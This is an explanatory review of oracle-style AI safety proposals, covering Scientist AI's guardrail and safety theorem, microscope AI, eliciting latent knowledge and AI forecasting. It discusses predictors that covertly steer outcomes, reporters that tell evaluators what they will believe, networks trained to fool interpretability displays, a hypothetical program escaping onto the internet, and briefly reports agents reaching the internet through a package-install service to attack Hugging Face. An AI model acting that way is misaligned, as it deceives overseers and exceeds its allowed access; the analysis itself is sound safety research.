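When many latent statements matter, the system samples their truth values several times and averages the results. The Explainer only proposes what to consider, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities.

The safety case focuses particularly on confident mistakes. If the tolerance is 10%, for example, the Predictor fails when it gives a probability above 95% where the posterior gives less than 90%, or makes the corresponding error near zero. Such failures provably become vanishingly rare with enough computing power if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, but that assumption is most of what a sceptic would doubt. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* presents the result as a limited kind of honesty, in which the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

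### Keeping consequences out of training

The second main ingredient is *consequence-invariant training*, which means that the loss, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the network must not depend on what happens, or on what anyone hopes or expects will happen, when people use its answers. As Lu and Bengio put it, the Predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change doesn't improve its score. Developers who later observe the effects of a published answer can add those observations as ordinary records to the data for a new training run.

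The Predictor still has to handle answers that change the outcome they predict. The design gives each published answer its own variable in the world model, which an operator can set by hand. In the bank run example, the operator could ask for the chance of failure if the regulator announces 50%, and get 63%. Each of these questions has one correct answer, so self-fulfilling predictions don't make the training target ambiguous.

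The *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the Predictor, chooses which forecast to announce, and it must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to choose the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to less harm, which here would be 10%. This rule prefers some outcomes over others but makes that preference public, whereas Heitzig's oracle breaks the tie with a rule that ignores outcomes.

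The safety case also includes a formal version of consequence invariance. Suppose a pointer moves one place each minute around a ring of twelve positions. If the published chance of a clockwise move is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden preference for position 3 could announce 75% whenever clockwise was the shorter way there and 25% otherwise. It would steer the pointer to position 3 while remaining perfectly calibrated.

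Now suppose that the pointer's starting position is random. Shifting all the labels one place round the ring gives a world exactly as probable as before. A consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers to matching questions:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σ is any relabelling of the future that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Its forecast then can't depend on where the pointer is, so it can't steer towards position 3. The safety case proves that the posterior has this property and requires the training process to treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike.

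The protection is weaker when the situation is less symmetrical. If the pointer moves along a line from a known starting point of zero, the remaining symmetry is between left and right, and a predictor that always pulled the pointer back towards zero would satisfy it. Most outcomes that people care about are even less symmetrical. For example, a bank's failure and its survival are rarely equally probable, so a relabelling can't swap them. The safety case includes no analysis of how many useful symmetries a realistic world has. According to the safety case, the formal property is also hard to check from a network's answers, and its exact relationship to the plain rule remains an open question.

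### The guardrail and its threshold

Even an honest answer can be harmful, so the design puts a *guardrail* between the Predictor and its users. People first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the system asks the Predictor how probable H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

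and withholds the answer if Δ is at or above a threshold α.

Whoever sets the threshold α has to remember that it limits the relative increase in the odds of H. Suppose α is 0.5. The system withholds an answer that raises the probability of H from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, because its Δ is about 1.1. It allows an answer that raises the probability from 1% to 1.2%, because its Δ is about 0.18, although this answer adds ten times as much risk in absolute terms.

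Many small increases can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000, from 1 in 10 million to roughly 1 in 450, though no single answer would come near the threshold. The safety case therefore includes a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase in the log-odds over the whole period of use. It relies on the assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within this limit, which people would have to check for each kind of harm.

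The arrangement also treats withholding an answer as the safe option. This is sensible when a user asks for a pathogen recipe, but in a hospital it may harm a patient. The safety case leaves such situations to a separate analysis.

### The theorem

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it can fail if the Predictor underestimates harm. In the safety case, a Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The main result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

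The theorem groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that every Predictor in a band is about equally far from the posterior. Write νₜ for the probability distribution over Predictors after t steps of training. Then

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

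The proof takes a few lines. Training always leaves the network in some band, and by definition the share of dangerous Predictors in that band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over all bands therefore can't exceed this bound. The difficulty is in showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, and the safety case offers arguments for this but no proof.

| What the safety case needs | Its status |
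|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss (small R_shell) | argued in general terms, not established for any specific harm |
| Training doesn't favour them much (small C_bad) | the theorem assumes a finite limit, and the case argues that it is small |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior stays within A_safe | assumed |
| The hypotheses include a correct causal model | required, on the grounds that programs can express any known scientific theory |
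| "x is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the network | assumed, with informal support |
| The Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask | assumed for the accuracy claims |

Readers who doubt the claim about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. If training continues until the Predictor matches the posterior, the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. The theorem is meant to cover training before that point, which no network will reach in practice.

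### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. The safety case uses the example of a guardrail meant to stop a mental-health chatbot from severely damaging many initially healthy users. To let this harm happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). The safety case presents this calculation as an illustration and doesn't rely on independence.

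An appendix puts the idea in geometric terms. Treat a Predictor's errors on d questions as a direction in a space of d dimensions, and suppose harm requires an unusually large share of the total squared error to fall in m of those dimensions. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is m/d. With a million questions of which 10,000 matter for the harm, that is 1%, and the probability of a share of 2% or more is below 10^(−849). The full bound on the dangerous share of a band is

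exp(K + K′ + ln N − dΨ).

Here dΨ measures the rarity just described, and N counts the harmful patterns. K′ accounts for starting settings that happen to favour those patterns, and K accounts for the effect of training. With these figures dΨ is about 1,957, so the bound would still be useful even if the other terms were very large.

However, a neural network's answers all depend on the same weights, so its errors don't point in random directions. For example, a Predictor that has learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 of the chatbot's flattering replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band held this false belief, the dangerous share would be around 1% instead of vanishingly small. According to the appendix, this happens in general when the harmful errors line up with directions in which many Predictors of similar loss differ.

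The safety case's best protection against such shared errors is the training loss. The safety case requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so a Predictor that was wrong about flattery would have a higher loss and end up in a worse band. But for rare harms the increase can be very small. Under logarithmic scoring, a Predictor that puts a one-in-1,000 harm at one in 100,000 adds only about 0.005 bits per question to its expected loss. If questions about harm make up 1% of the training weight, its average loss rises by 0.00005 bits, which could easily be too small to notice among its ordinary errors. Developers could give rare harms more weight, but they would first have to know which harms to ask about.

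### Does training favour them?

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that distinguishes dangerous Predictors from others with the same loss. Training does favour other properties, such as being easy for the optimiser to reach, so it could favour a dangerous Predictor that happened to have them. According to the safety case, any such correlation should be accidental and limited.

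Hubinger's argument about learned optimisers is a reason to doubt this. If a compact internal planner is a good way to predict a complicated world, training may favour networks that contain one, even though the loss has no term for consequences. According to the safety case, the source of the errors doesn't matter, because errors from a planner and ordinary inaccuracies must form the same rare pattern to cause the harm. This is a good reply if R_shell is something like 10^(−849), because the product would be tiny even if training very strongly favoured planners. If R_shell is closer to one in a million, the bound becomes worthless once training favours planners by a million to one.

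Experiments could refute the claims more easily than confirm them. The safety case proposes training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones at similar levels of loss. Finding many would show that R_shell, or the effect of training, is too large, but finding none would prove little because the search might have missed them. Another proposed test checks whether anything the optimiser responds to, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which networks a proxy measure rates as dangerous.

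A network might also represent information internally that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of getting at this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI partly addresses the problem by making the system reason through explicit statements, each with a probability that training checks against the others. A hidden planner would then either show up in the explanations or produce a pattern of errors that the theorem covers. According to the safety case, however, the network could also contain beliefs that no statement expresses.

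### Safe according to the posterior

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the actual risk. Suppose a new solvent is lethal when mixed with a common cleaner, but nothing in the data suggests this, and the posterior puts the risk at one in a million. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would recommend the mixture. The theorem would not count that Predictor as dangerous, because its error comes from the posterior. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or prompts written to trick the system. Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee is against harm that the AI does "of its own accord." The guarantee also applies only to a single Predictor, and nobody has worked out what happens when several interact.

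More troublingly, the posterior could also be wrong because its prior favours short programs, like the universal prior that Christiano called malign. The safety case's answer is that a hypothesis involving a malicious agent would show up in the Explainer's explanations and would also make the guardrail stricter, since a higher probability of a malicious agent should raise the predicted probability of harm.

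That answer works for hypotheses that describe an agent and predict its misdeeds. It doesn't clearly work for Christiano's case, where the agent's own output serves as the prediction. If such a hypothesis dominated, the posterior's estimate of harm would itself be false, and that posterior is used in the theorem to determine which Predictors are dangerous. The safety case assumes a neutral prior and neutral data, and doesn't analyse data that somebody has selected to make the posterior harmful.

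### Criticism from outside

Most of the detailed independent criticism concerns the 2025 proposal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, first objects that a successful system, asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an agent to do the job. The oracle that names the most productive of a million robot programs poses the same problem, and honesty doesn't solve it. The guardrail in the 2026 design would help if H covered disasters caused by such an agent and the Predictor predicted them.

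*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without taking actions, because a correlation fits several causal explanations equally well. A commenter answered that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The post's author replied that a system relying on human statements would only be indexing human knowledge. But the system could also learn from records of experiments. A randomised drug trial shows whether the drug works, and someone who only reads the results learns this as well as the doctors who gave the drug. It is harder to settle who would choose the next experiment. The safety case gives that job to people or to the scaffold, so the Predictor never has to act.

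The author expects this separation to keep Scientist AI behind rivals that explore freely, and doubts that training on human text can avoid the malicious characters in it. The conversion into communication acts is meant to deal with those characters, but only a trained system could show whether it works. Another complaint, that Bengio's team wanted an AI that could predict the world without modelling itself, no longer applies because the 2026 version explicitly models the effects of its own published answers.

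### No working system so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no working Scientist AI or test results for one. The experimental paper on the page, the study of disturbed activations, tested existing language models. Press coverage that month, such as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, still described the system as under construction. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. The immediate aim, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

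Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. He also thinks it could be more capable than current methods. Wiblin doubted this, since the big companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

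Money and time are the more immediate obstacles. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview, but a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. Some critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter. Bengio said the next year or two would require a lot of engineering, for which he needed more computing power and staff.

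## Getting answers out of the debug output

Scientist AI would answer questions about ordinary statements, whereas the learner in the LessWrong thread has only a debug view. Its defender in *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* conceded that somebody would have to understand the learner's internal representations to use this view, and that a learner without goals might never think about what its operators want to know. These problems don't make the learner less safe, but they make it doubtful that anyone could use it, and some ways of making it usable would bring back the dangers the design was meant to avoid.

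### Reading a model instead of asking it

Small models are easy to read. Suppose a statistician fits the prices of flats in a city to their size and their distance from a station, and gets

price = 40,000 + 5,000 × (square metres) − 20 × (metres to the station).

Anyone can see from the formula, without running any predictions, that moving 100 metres further from the station lowers the price by about 2,000.

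Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks, hoped people could learn from large networks in the same way. Evan Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Developers would train a predictor on a lot of data, inspect it to see what it had learned, and use those findings to decide what to do. Olah calls this *microscope AI*. He compares an ordinary oracle to Google Translate, which gives people translations. A microscope would give them the knowledge of languages that is inside Google Translate but never appears in its output.

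This is close to what the thread's defender had in mind. If nobody reads the predictions, none of them can come true by being announced. But the findings can still change what people do, and people can still misuse them.

Olah thought people could translate a whole network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines. In his theory, very simple models are readable, like the formula for flats, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack room for the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Still larger ones become clearer again, and Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to stop at around human level, where networks would start to use equally precise concepts that are alien to people.

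If he is right, a microscope works worst where people could learn the most from it. Hubinger suspected that the decline only reflects the limits of human readers. Readers with AI assistance might not experience it, but they would need some reason to trust the assistants.

Researchers can test their tools with what Olah's team called an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance to make it label any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another has to find the alteration by inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes. Using the same tools during training is riskier. Olah and his co-authors suggested rewarding networks for reasoning that looks right in the display, but warned that this might produce networks that fool the people reading the display. The debug output is trustworthy partly because networks aren't trained to make it look good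 to readers, and this method would train them to do so.

Olah himself doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, and mainly hoped for other benefits from interpretability, such as being able to check a system before its release.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The most complete demonstration so far comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

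AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation AlphaZero chose and some it rejected, and recorded the network's activations at each move. They looked for a weighted sum of the activations that was higher for the chosen continuation than for the rejected ones at every move, using as few nonzero weights as possible. They treated those weights as a concept.

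Suppose a layer had only two activations. Along the preferred continuation they are (0.9, 0.2) and then (0.8, 0.6), and along a rejected one they are (0.3, 0.5) and then (0.4, 0.1). The first activation is higher in the preferred continuation both times, but the second is higher only once. A weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second therefore meets the condition. The layers the researchers searched had 16,384 activations each.

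Most concepts found this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- To test whether a concept could be taught, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
- To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reproduce its weights better than patterns in human games could. This eliminated another 27.1% of those that remained.

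Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 concepts passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
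| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later.

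Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The sample is tiny, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped rule that out. The researchers ran a similar comparison with the AI student, which improved more when they taught it with a concept's own positions than with random ones.

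The experiment is also only partly a case of learning from a model's internals. The researchers used the activations to choose the lessons, but the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, which are its output. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, and warned that their descriptions might not capture them. This matters little in chess, because a player can learn from examples and an engine can check the result. It would matter more for a predictor's representation of why a drug is toxic. The method also relies on AlphaZero's preference for some continuations over others, which a pure predictor lacks.

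### The diamond in the vault

If people can't read a network directly, they might train it to describe its knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could fail even if the network has no intent to deceive.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions by the machinery. A separate program searches for sequences where the forecast still shows the diamond. Some of these keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The camera shows the same picture in both cases, but to predict it correctly in the second, the predictor must in some way represent the photograph. The problem is how to get that information out of the predictor.

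The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then use it on difficult ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well in training:

- A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, for instance, and the translator would turn that into "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
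- A *human simulator* takes the predicted picture, works out what a person would conclude from it, and gives that as the answer.

Suppose the developers use 1,000 training cases and label all of them correctly. Both reporters get every case right, so the training data can't favour either. When the thief uses a photograph that would fool anyone, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. If the developers had been fooled in ten of the training cases, the direct translator would have matched only 990 labels and the human simulator all 1,000, so training would have favoured the human simulator.

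More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on having too many sensors for a powerful search to defeat. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later proposed in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* to tell a real diamond from a faked picture by how the predictor arrives at its forecast. Normally it predicts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. If it predicts the same picture for some unusual reason, the operators should investigate, even if they don't understand the reason.

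The goalless learner has no program searching for ways to make things look good, so the main source of faked pictures in the vault example is absent. The reporter could still describe what people will believe instead of what is true, because people fake records and make mistakes without an AI's help. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe could get an accurate account of what its doctors will believe, even if those doctors are wrong.

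### A proof that good feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turns this argument into theorems. It uses the kind of diagram that Everitt, one of the co-authors, had earlier used to analyse incentives. It defines an honest answer as the one that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, so an honest answer can be false if the model is wrong.

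One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict. Every system that scores as well as possible on their feedback is then dishonest, because it gives the answer the evaluator would accept even when that answer is wrong. The other theorem assumes perfect feedback during training. Training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation that training leaves out and the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well.

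Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. This is a fair warning, but the second theorem shows only that a bad result is possible, not how likely it is. Scientist AI's training also isn't meant to be neutral between equally good performers, because its prior favours short explanations. That helps if "the diamond is gone" is simpler to represent than "a person would think the diamond is there". It may not be, because a predictor that has learned from the internet already has a detailed model of what people think, and a reporter could use that model with little added complexity.

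The theorems also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues spent much of their effort on the case where the variables differ, and Olah expected them to differ for networks above human level. It is hard even to define an honest answer about something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

A microscope avoids training a reporter but doesn't completely escape the problem. Researchers often find a concept in a network by collecting labelled examples and looking for a pattern in the activations that matches the labels. If people labelled the examples by looking at pictures, the pattern could stand for the diamond or for the appearance of a diamond. A method that uses no labels, like the one for AlphaZero, avoids people's labelling mistakes, but then nobody knows what the patterns mean. Researchers can sometimes find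 out by staging a theft and checking whether the pattern follows the diamond or its appearance, but this works only for tricks they can think of.

### Thoughts that a model could put into words

Anthropic published a finding in July 2026 that might make internal states easier to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, is about the representations inside Claude models that a model could express in words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to mental images and plans, which people can describe and deliberately use, whereas they have no access to the brain processing that keeps them upright.

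The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a small amount of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed one version of the theory, commented on the work with his colleague Naccache in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They write that Gurnee and colleagues found the reportable representations in a band of the model's middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache had discussed the study with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while it was under way, and some of its later findings were partly a response to their questions.

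The researchers use a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. In a language model, it can connect an activation in a middle layer with the words that activation makes more likely. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public weights and concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

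This is attractive for an oracle because operators could read part of the model's state in words without having to train a reporter on human judgements. If the word "photograph" were active while the model predicted a picture of a diamond, that would be a useful clue.

But a tool that looks for concepts a model could put into words will miss those the model has no words for, which may include the most valuable discoveries. AlphaZero's concepts, for example, had no names. Claude has also had a lot of training as an assistant, unlike models trained only to predict text. Those models lacked the circuit that detects injected concepts, so researchers would have to check whether they have this kind of workspace at all.

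### Who decides what to work out

Even a perfectly readable network doesn't contain every answer that follows from what it has learned. A network that has learned long multiplication doesn't store the product of 48,317 and 9,206, so somebody has to run it on those two numbers. Similarly, a network might have learned enough chemistry to determine whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, without having done so for any particular molecule. If each molecule takes an hour, a million would take one computer about 114 years, so something has to determine which molecules come first.

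A person could choose which programs to run, as the defender in the thread suggested, or the choice could follow a fixed schedule like the one behind the speed prior. Such a schedule doesn't depend on any goal, but nearly all the computing time goes to useless programs.

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes suggests that programmers could also specify by hand which parts of the world the system needs to model especially accurately, though he wasn't very confident about this. They could do this by weighting the training data. If 1% of the records concern Alzheimer's disease and errors on those records count 20 times as much, they make up about 17% of the total weight.

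This is harder for long chains of reasoning. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible chains. People can't direct the search step by step, and working through the chains on a fixed schedule would take too long. A useful system therefore has to learn which steps are promising, and it will choose steps for what they lead to.

That need not make it an agent in the world. A program that searches for a proof can score each step by whether it brings a valid proof closer, and nothing outside the computer affects that score. A chess program's optimisation is closed in the same way. If developers instead score the search by how pleased the operators are with the results, it is no longer closed, and the program could learn to work on questions whose answers the operators will like. A learned program can therefore choose the steps towards answering a question that people have chosen,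 provided that the program's score depends only on the problem.

One commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that such a boundary would hold. Byrnes had argued that a program with no model of the outside world can repeat a trick it has stumbled on but can't plan one, and asked how such a program could cause a global catastrophe. The commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill its memory with zeros. By luck it finds a security flaw and fills other programs' memory too, then discovers that some network requests bring back more zeros. It disables the internet and eventually generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The commenter admitted that this would take a lot of luck, but said that evolution, a similarly simple process, has produced very complex results. Byrnes's argument still seems reasonable for a chess program, but he explicitly excluded programs that model the world,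 which an oracle does.

The commenter also recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same computer couldn't run. A search program under time pressure could learn to do something similar. Strict limits on memory and processor time would prevent that trick.

### Asking a system that doesn't know it is being asked

Questioning Byrnes's self-unaware oracle is also difficult because its world model gives no special label to the system itself. The model may represent English very well, but it doesn't represent a question as addressed to the system or anyone as waiting for its reply. Byrnes would put simple, unintelligent software between the operators and the model to turn each question into a conditional prediction, run the calculation and write the result to disk.

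In Byrnes's cancer example, the software looks for the most probable scenario that includes a cure. He compares this to giving a text predictor the start of a sentence about scientists discovering a cure in 2030 and letting it fill in the rest, so that the cure is a detail of the predicted story.

A search for the most probable scenario would return something too vague to use, because "Somebody finds a drug that works" is always at least as probable as any story that names the drug. The search therefore has to specify a level of detail, such as the compound and the dose. It also has to add up the probabilities of all the stories in which the same drug works. Suppose one story about drug A has a probability of 3%, and 50 different stories about drug B have a probability of 0.2% each. The most probable single story is about drug A, but drug B is more likely to be the cure, with a total probability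 of 10%.

Byrnes noticed another problem, which is that the least improbable scenario in which nobody has cancer any more might be that a plague has killed everyone. The operators could reject that scenario and ask for the next one, but it might also involve a plague, which the description could omit as an irrelevant detail. He recommends checking that a scenario's probability isn't extremely small, and asking follow-up questions about how the treatment works in cells and how it would affect life expectancy and the environment. He expects the answers to be imperfect but never manipulative.

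Follow-up questions only help with dangers that somebody thinks to ask about. They also depend on the software finding the right variables in the model. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that newspapers will announce a real cure next year and a 4-in-1,000 chance that they will announce a false one. If the software searches for worlds in which the announcement appears, the treatment won't work in four out of five of them. To search for worlds in which the treatment works, the software has to locate "the treatment works" among the predictor's internal variables and distinguish it from "people believe the treatment works". Simple interface software can't solve this problem, which is the same as that of the diamond in the vault.

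## What such a predictor could be used for

Confusing "the treatment works" with "people believe the treatment works" matters more in some uses of an oracle than in others. A forecast of next month's oil price can be checked in a month, but someone who asks whether a new AI design is safe may discover that the answer was wrong too late to prevent harm. The proposed uses also differ in how much searching and acting they require, and some need much more than a predictor.

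### Forecasting

Ordinary forecasting is the least demanding use. Each question has a date and a definite outcome, and the answer is a probability. For years, *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, were the best at this. As of late 2026, AI systems do about as well on typical contest questions.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

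Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of its Pro Forecasters and a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the Pros, so a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots relative to Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
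| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. But when forecasters are ranked individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the typical bot is much weaker than the best ones.

Results from ForecastBench, another test, are more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells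 human forecasts, but it is easy to check its point that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting-market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the forecasters with enough results to test, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the prices that came with the questions. An oracle that mostly repeats market prices is little help on questions that have no betting market.

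### Are these forecasters predictors?

The contest winners are usually language models inside software that guides them through a research process, so they don't much resemble the learner in the LessWrong thread. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one of these systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Another bot worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one contest question, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

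*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other work, cites a live test in which removing search made a system's squared error 3.6 times as large. In the autumn 2025 contest, the five best bots, which added software to a model, beat the same kind of model without that software by 5 to 11 points per question. According to the review, that gap is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

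These systems are agents while they do their research, because they choose each search based on what they expect it to reveal. The final number can still be an honest prediction. Some start-ups improve their bots by re-running them on old questions with snapshots of old data. Like training on old bank records, this doesn't reward the bots for influencing events. But the research requires a connection to the outside world. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face first reached the internet through a service meant only for installing software packages.

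*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, comes closer to pure prediction. Language models judged which of two live Kickstarter projects would raise more money, for every pair among 30 projects and in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The study claims that the models outperformed people, and neither averaging many forecasts nor combining people with models beat the best single model. This is an easy case for a pure predictor, because somebody has already chosen the options and gathered the information.

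### Forecasts for people who have to decide

Somebody making a decision needs forecasts of what will happen if they take a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, around November 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

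Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose half of all summers are hot. Without extra lifeguards, the chance that somebody drowns at a town's beach is 30% in a hot summer and 10% in a cool one. Extra lifeguards cut both figures by a third. The town hires them in 90% of hot summers and 10% of cool ones. An accurate predictor given only whether the town hired extra lifeguards will forecast a 19% chance of a drowning with them and 12% without them. The extra lifeguards appear to increase the risk because the town usually hires them in hot summers, when drownings are more likely.

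The town needs to know what would happen if it hired the extra lifeguards whatever the weather. Averaging over hot and cool summers gives 13% with them and 20% without. An AI can do the same with far more variables than a person could manage. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing it with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

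This limitation also affects the more ambitious uses, because a guardrail has to estimate what an action would cause, and so does any program that uses a predictor to choose actions.

### Scientific hypotheses

A predictor trained on molecules labelled by whether they worked as drugs can rank new molecules that people suggest, and doctors can test the highest-ranked ones. But if nobody has thought of the right explanation for a disease, part of the system has to propose it, as the Explainer would in Scientist AI.

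Science also depends on choosing good experiments. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,024 milligrams, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic. Researchers who always test the middle of the remaining range can find the threshold to within one milligram in ten tests, while researchers who test doses at random need about 2,000 on average. A learner that can only read about experiments other people happened to do is closer to the researchers who test at random.

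But choosing the next dose doesn't require a system with goals in the world. The researchers can ask the predictor how likely each dose is to be toxic and test the one nearest 50%. With no other information, that is the middle of the range. A simple program could apply the same rule. Choosing an experiment is much harder when nobody can list the options in advance, because a person or system then has to invent them and judge which are worth the money.

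### Designing safe AI or enhancing people

One commenter under *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* wanted to build an oracle quickly and use it to design technologies that enhance human intelligence, so that people could stay in charge. The commenter wouldn't have trusted a single enhanced person, and suggested connecting 100 or 1,000 people to a shared system that would enhance them all at the same pace.

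Another participant doubted that people's values would survive the process, and thought researchers understood how an artificial agent should work better than they understood how to re-engineer a brain. The first commenter answered that the oracle would work out those details. The reply was, "You are conditioning the hard part on solving the hard part."

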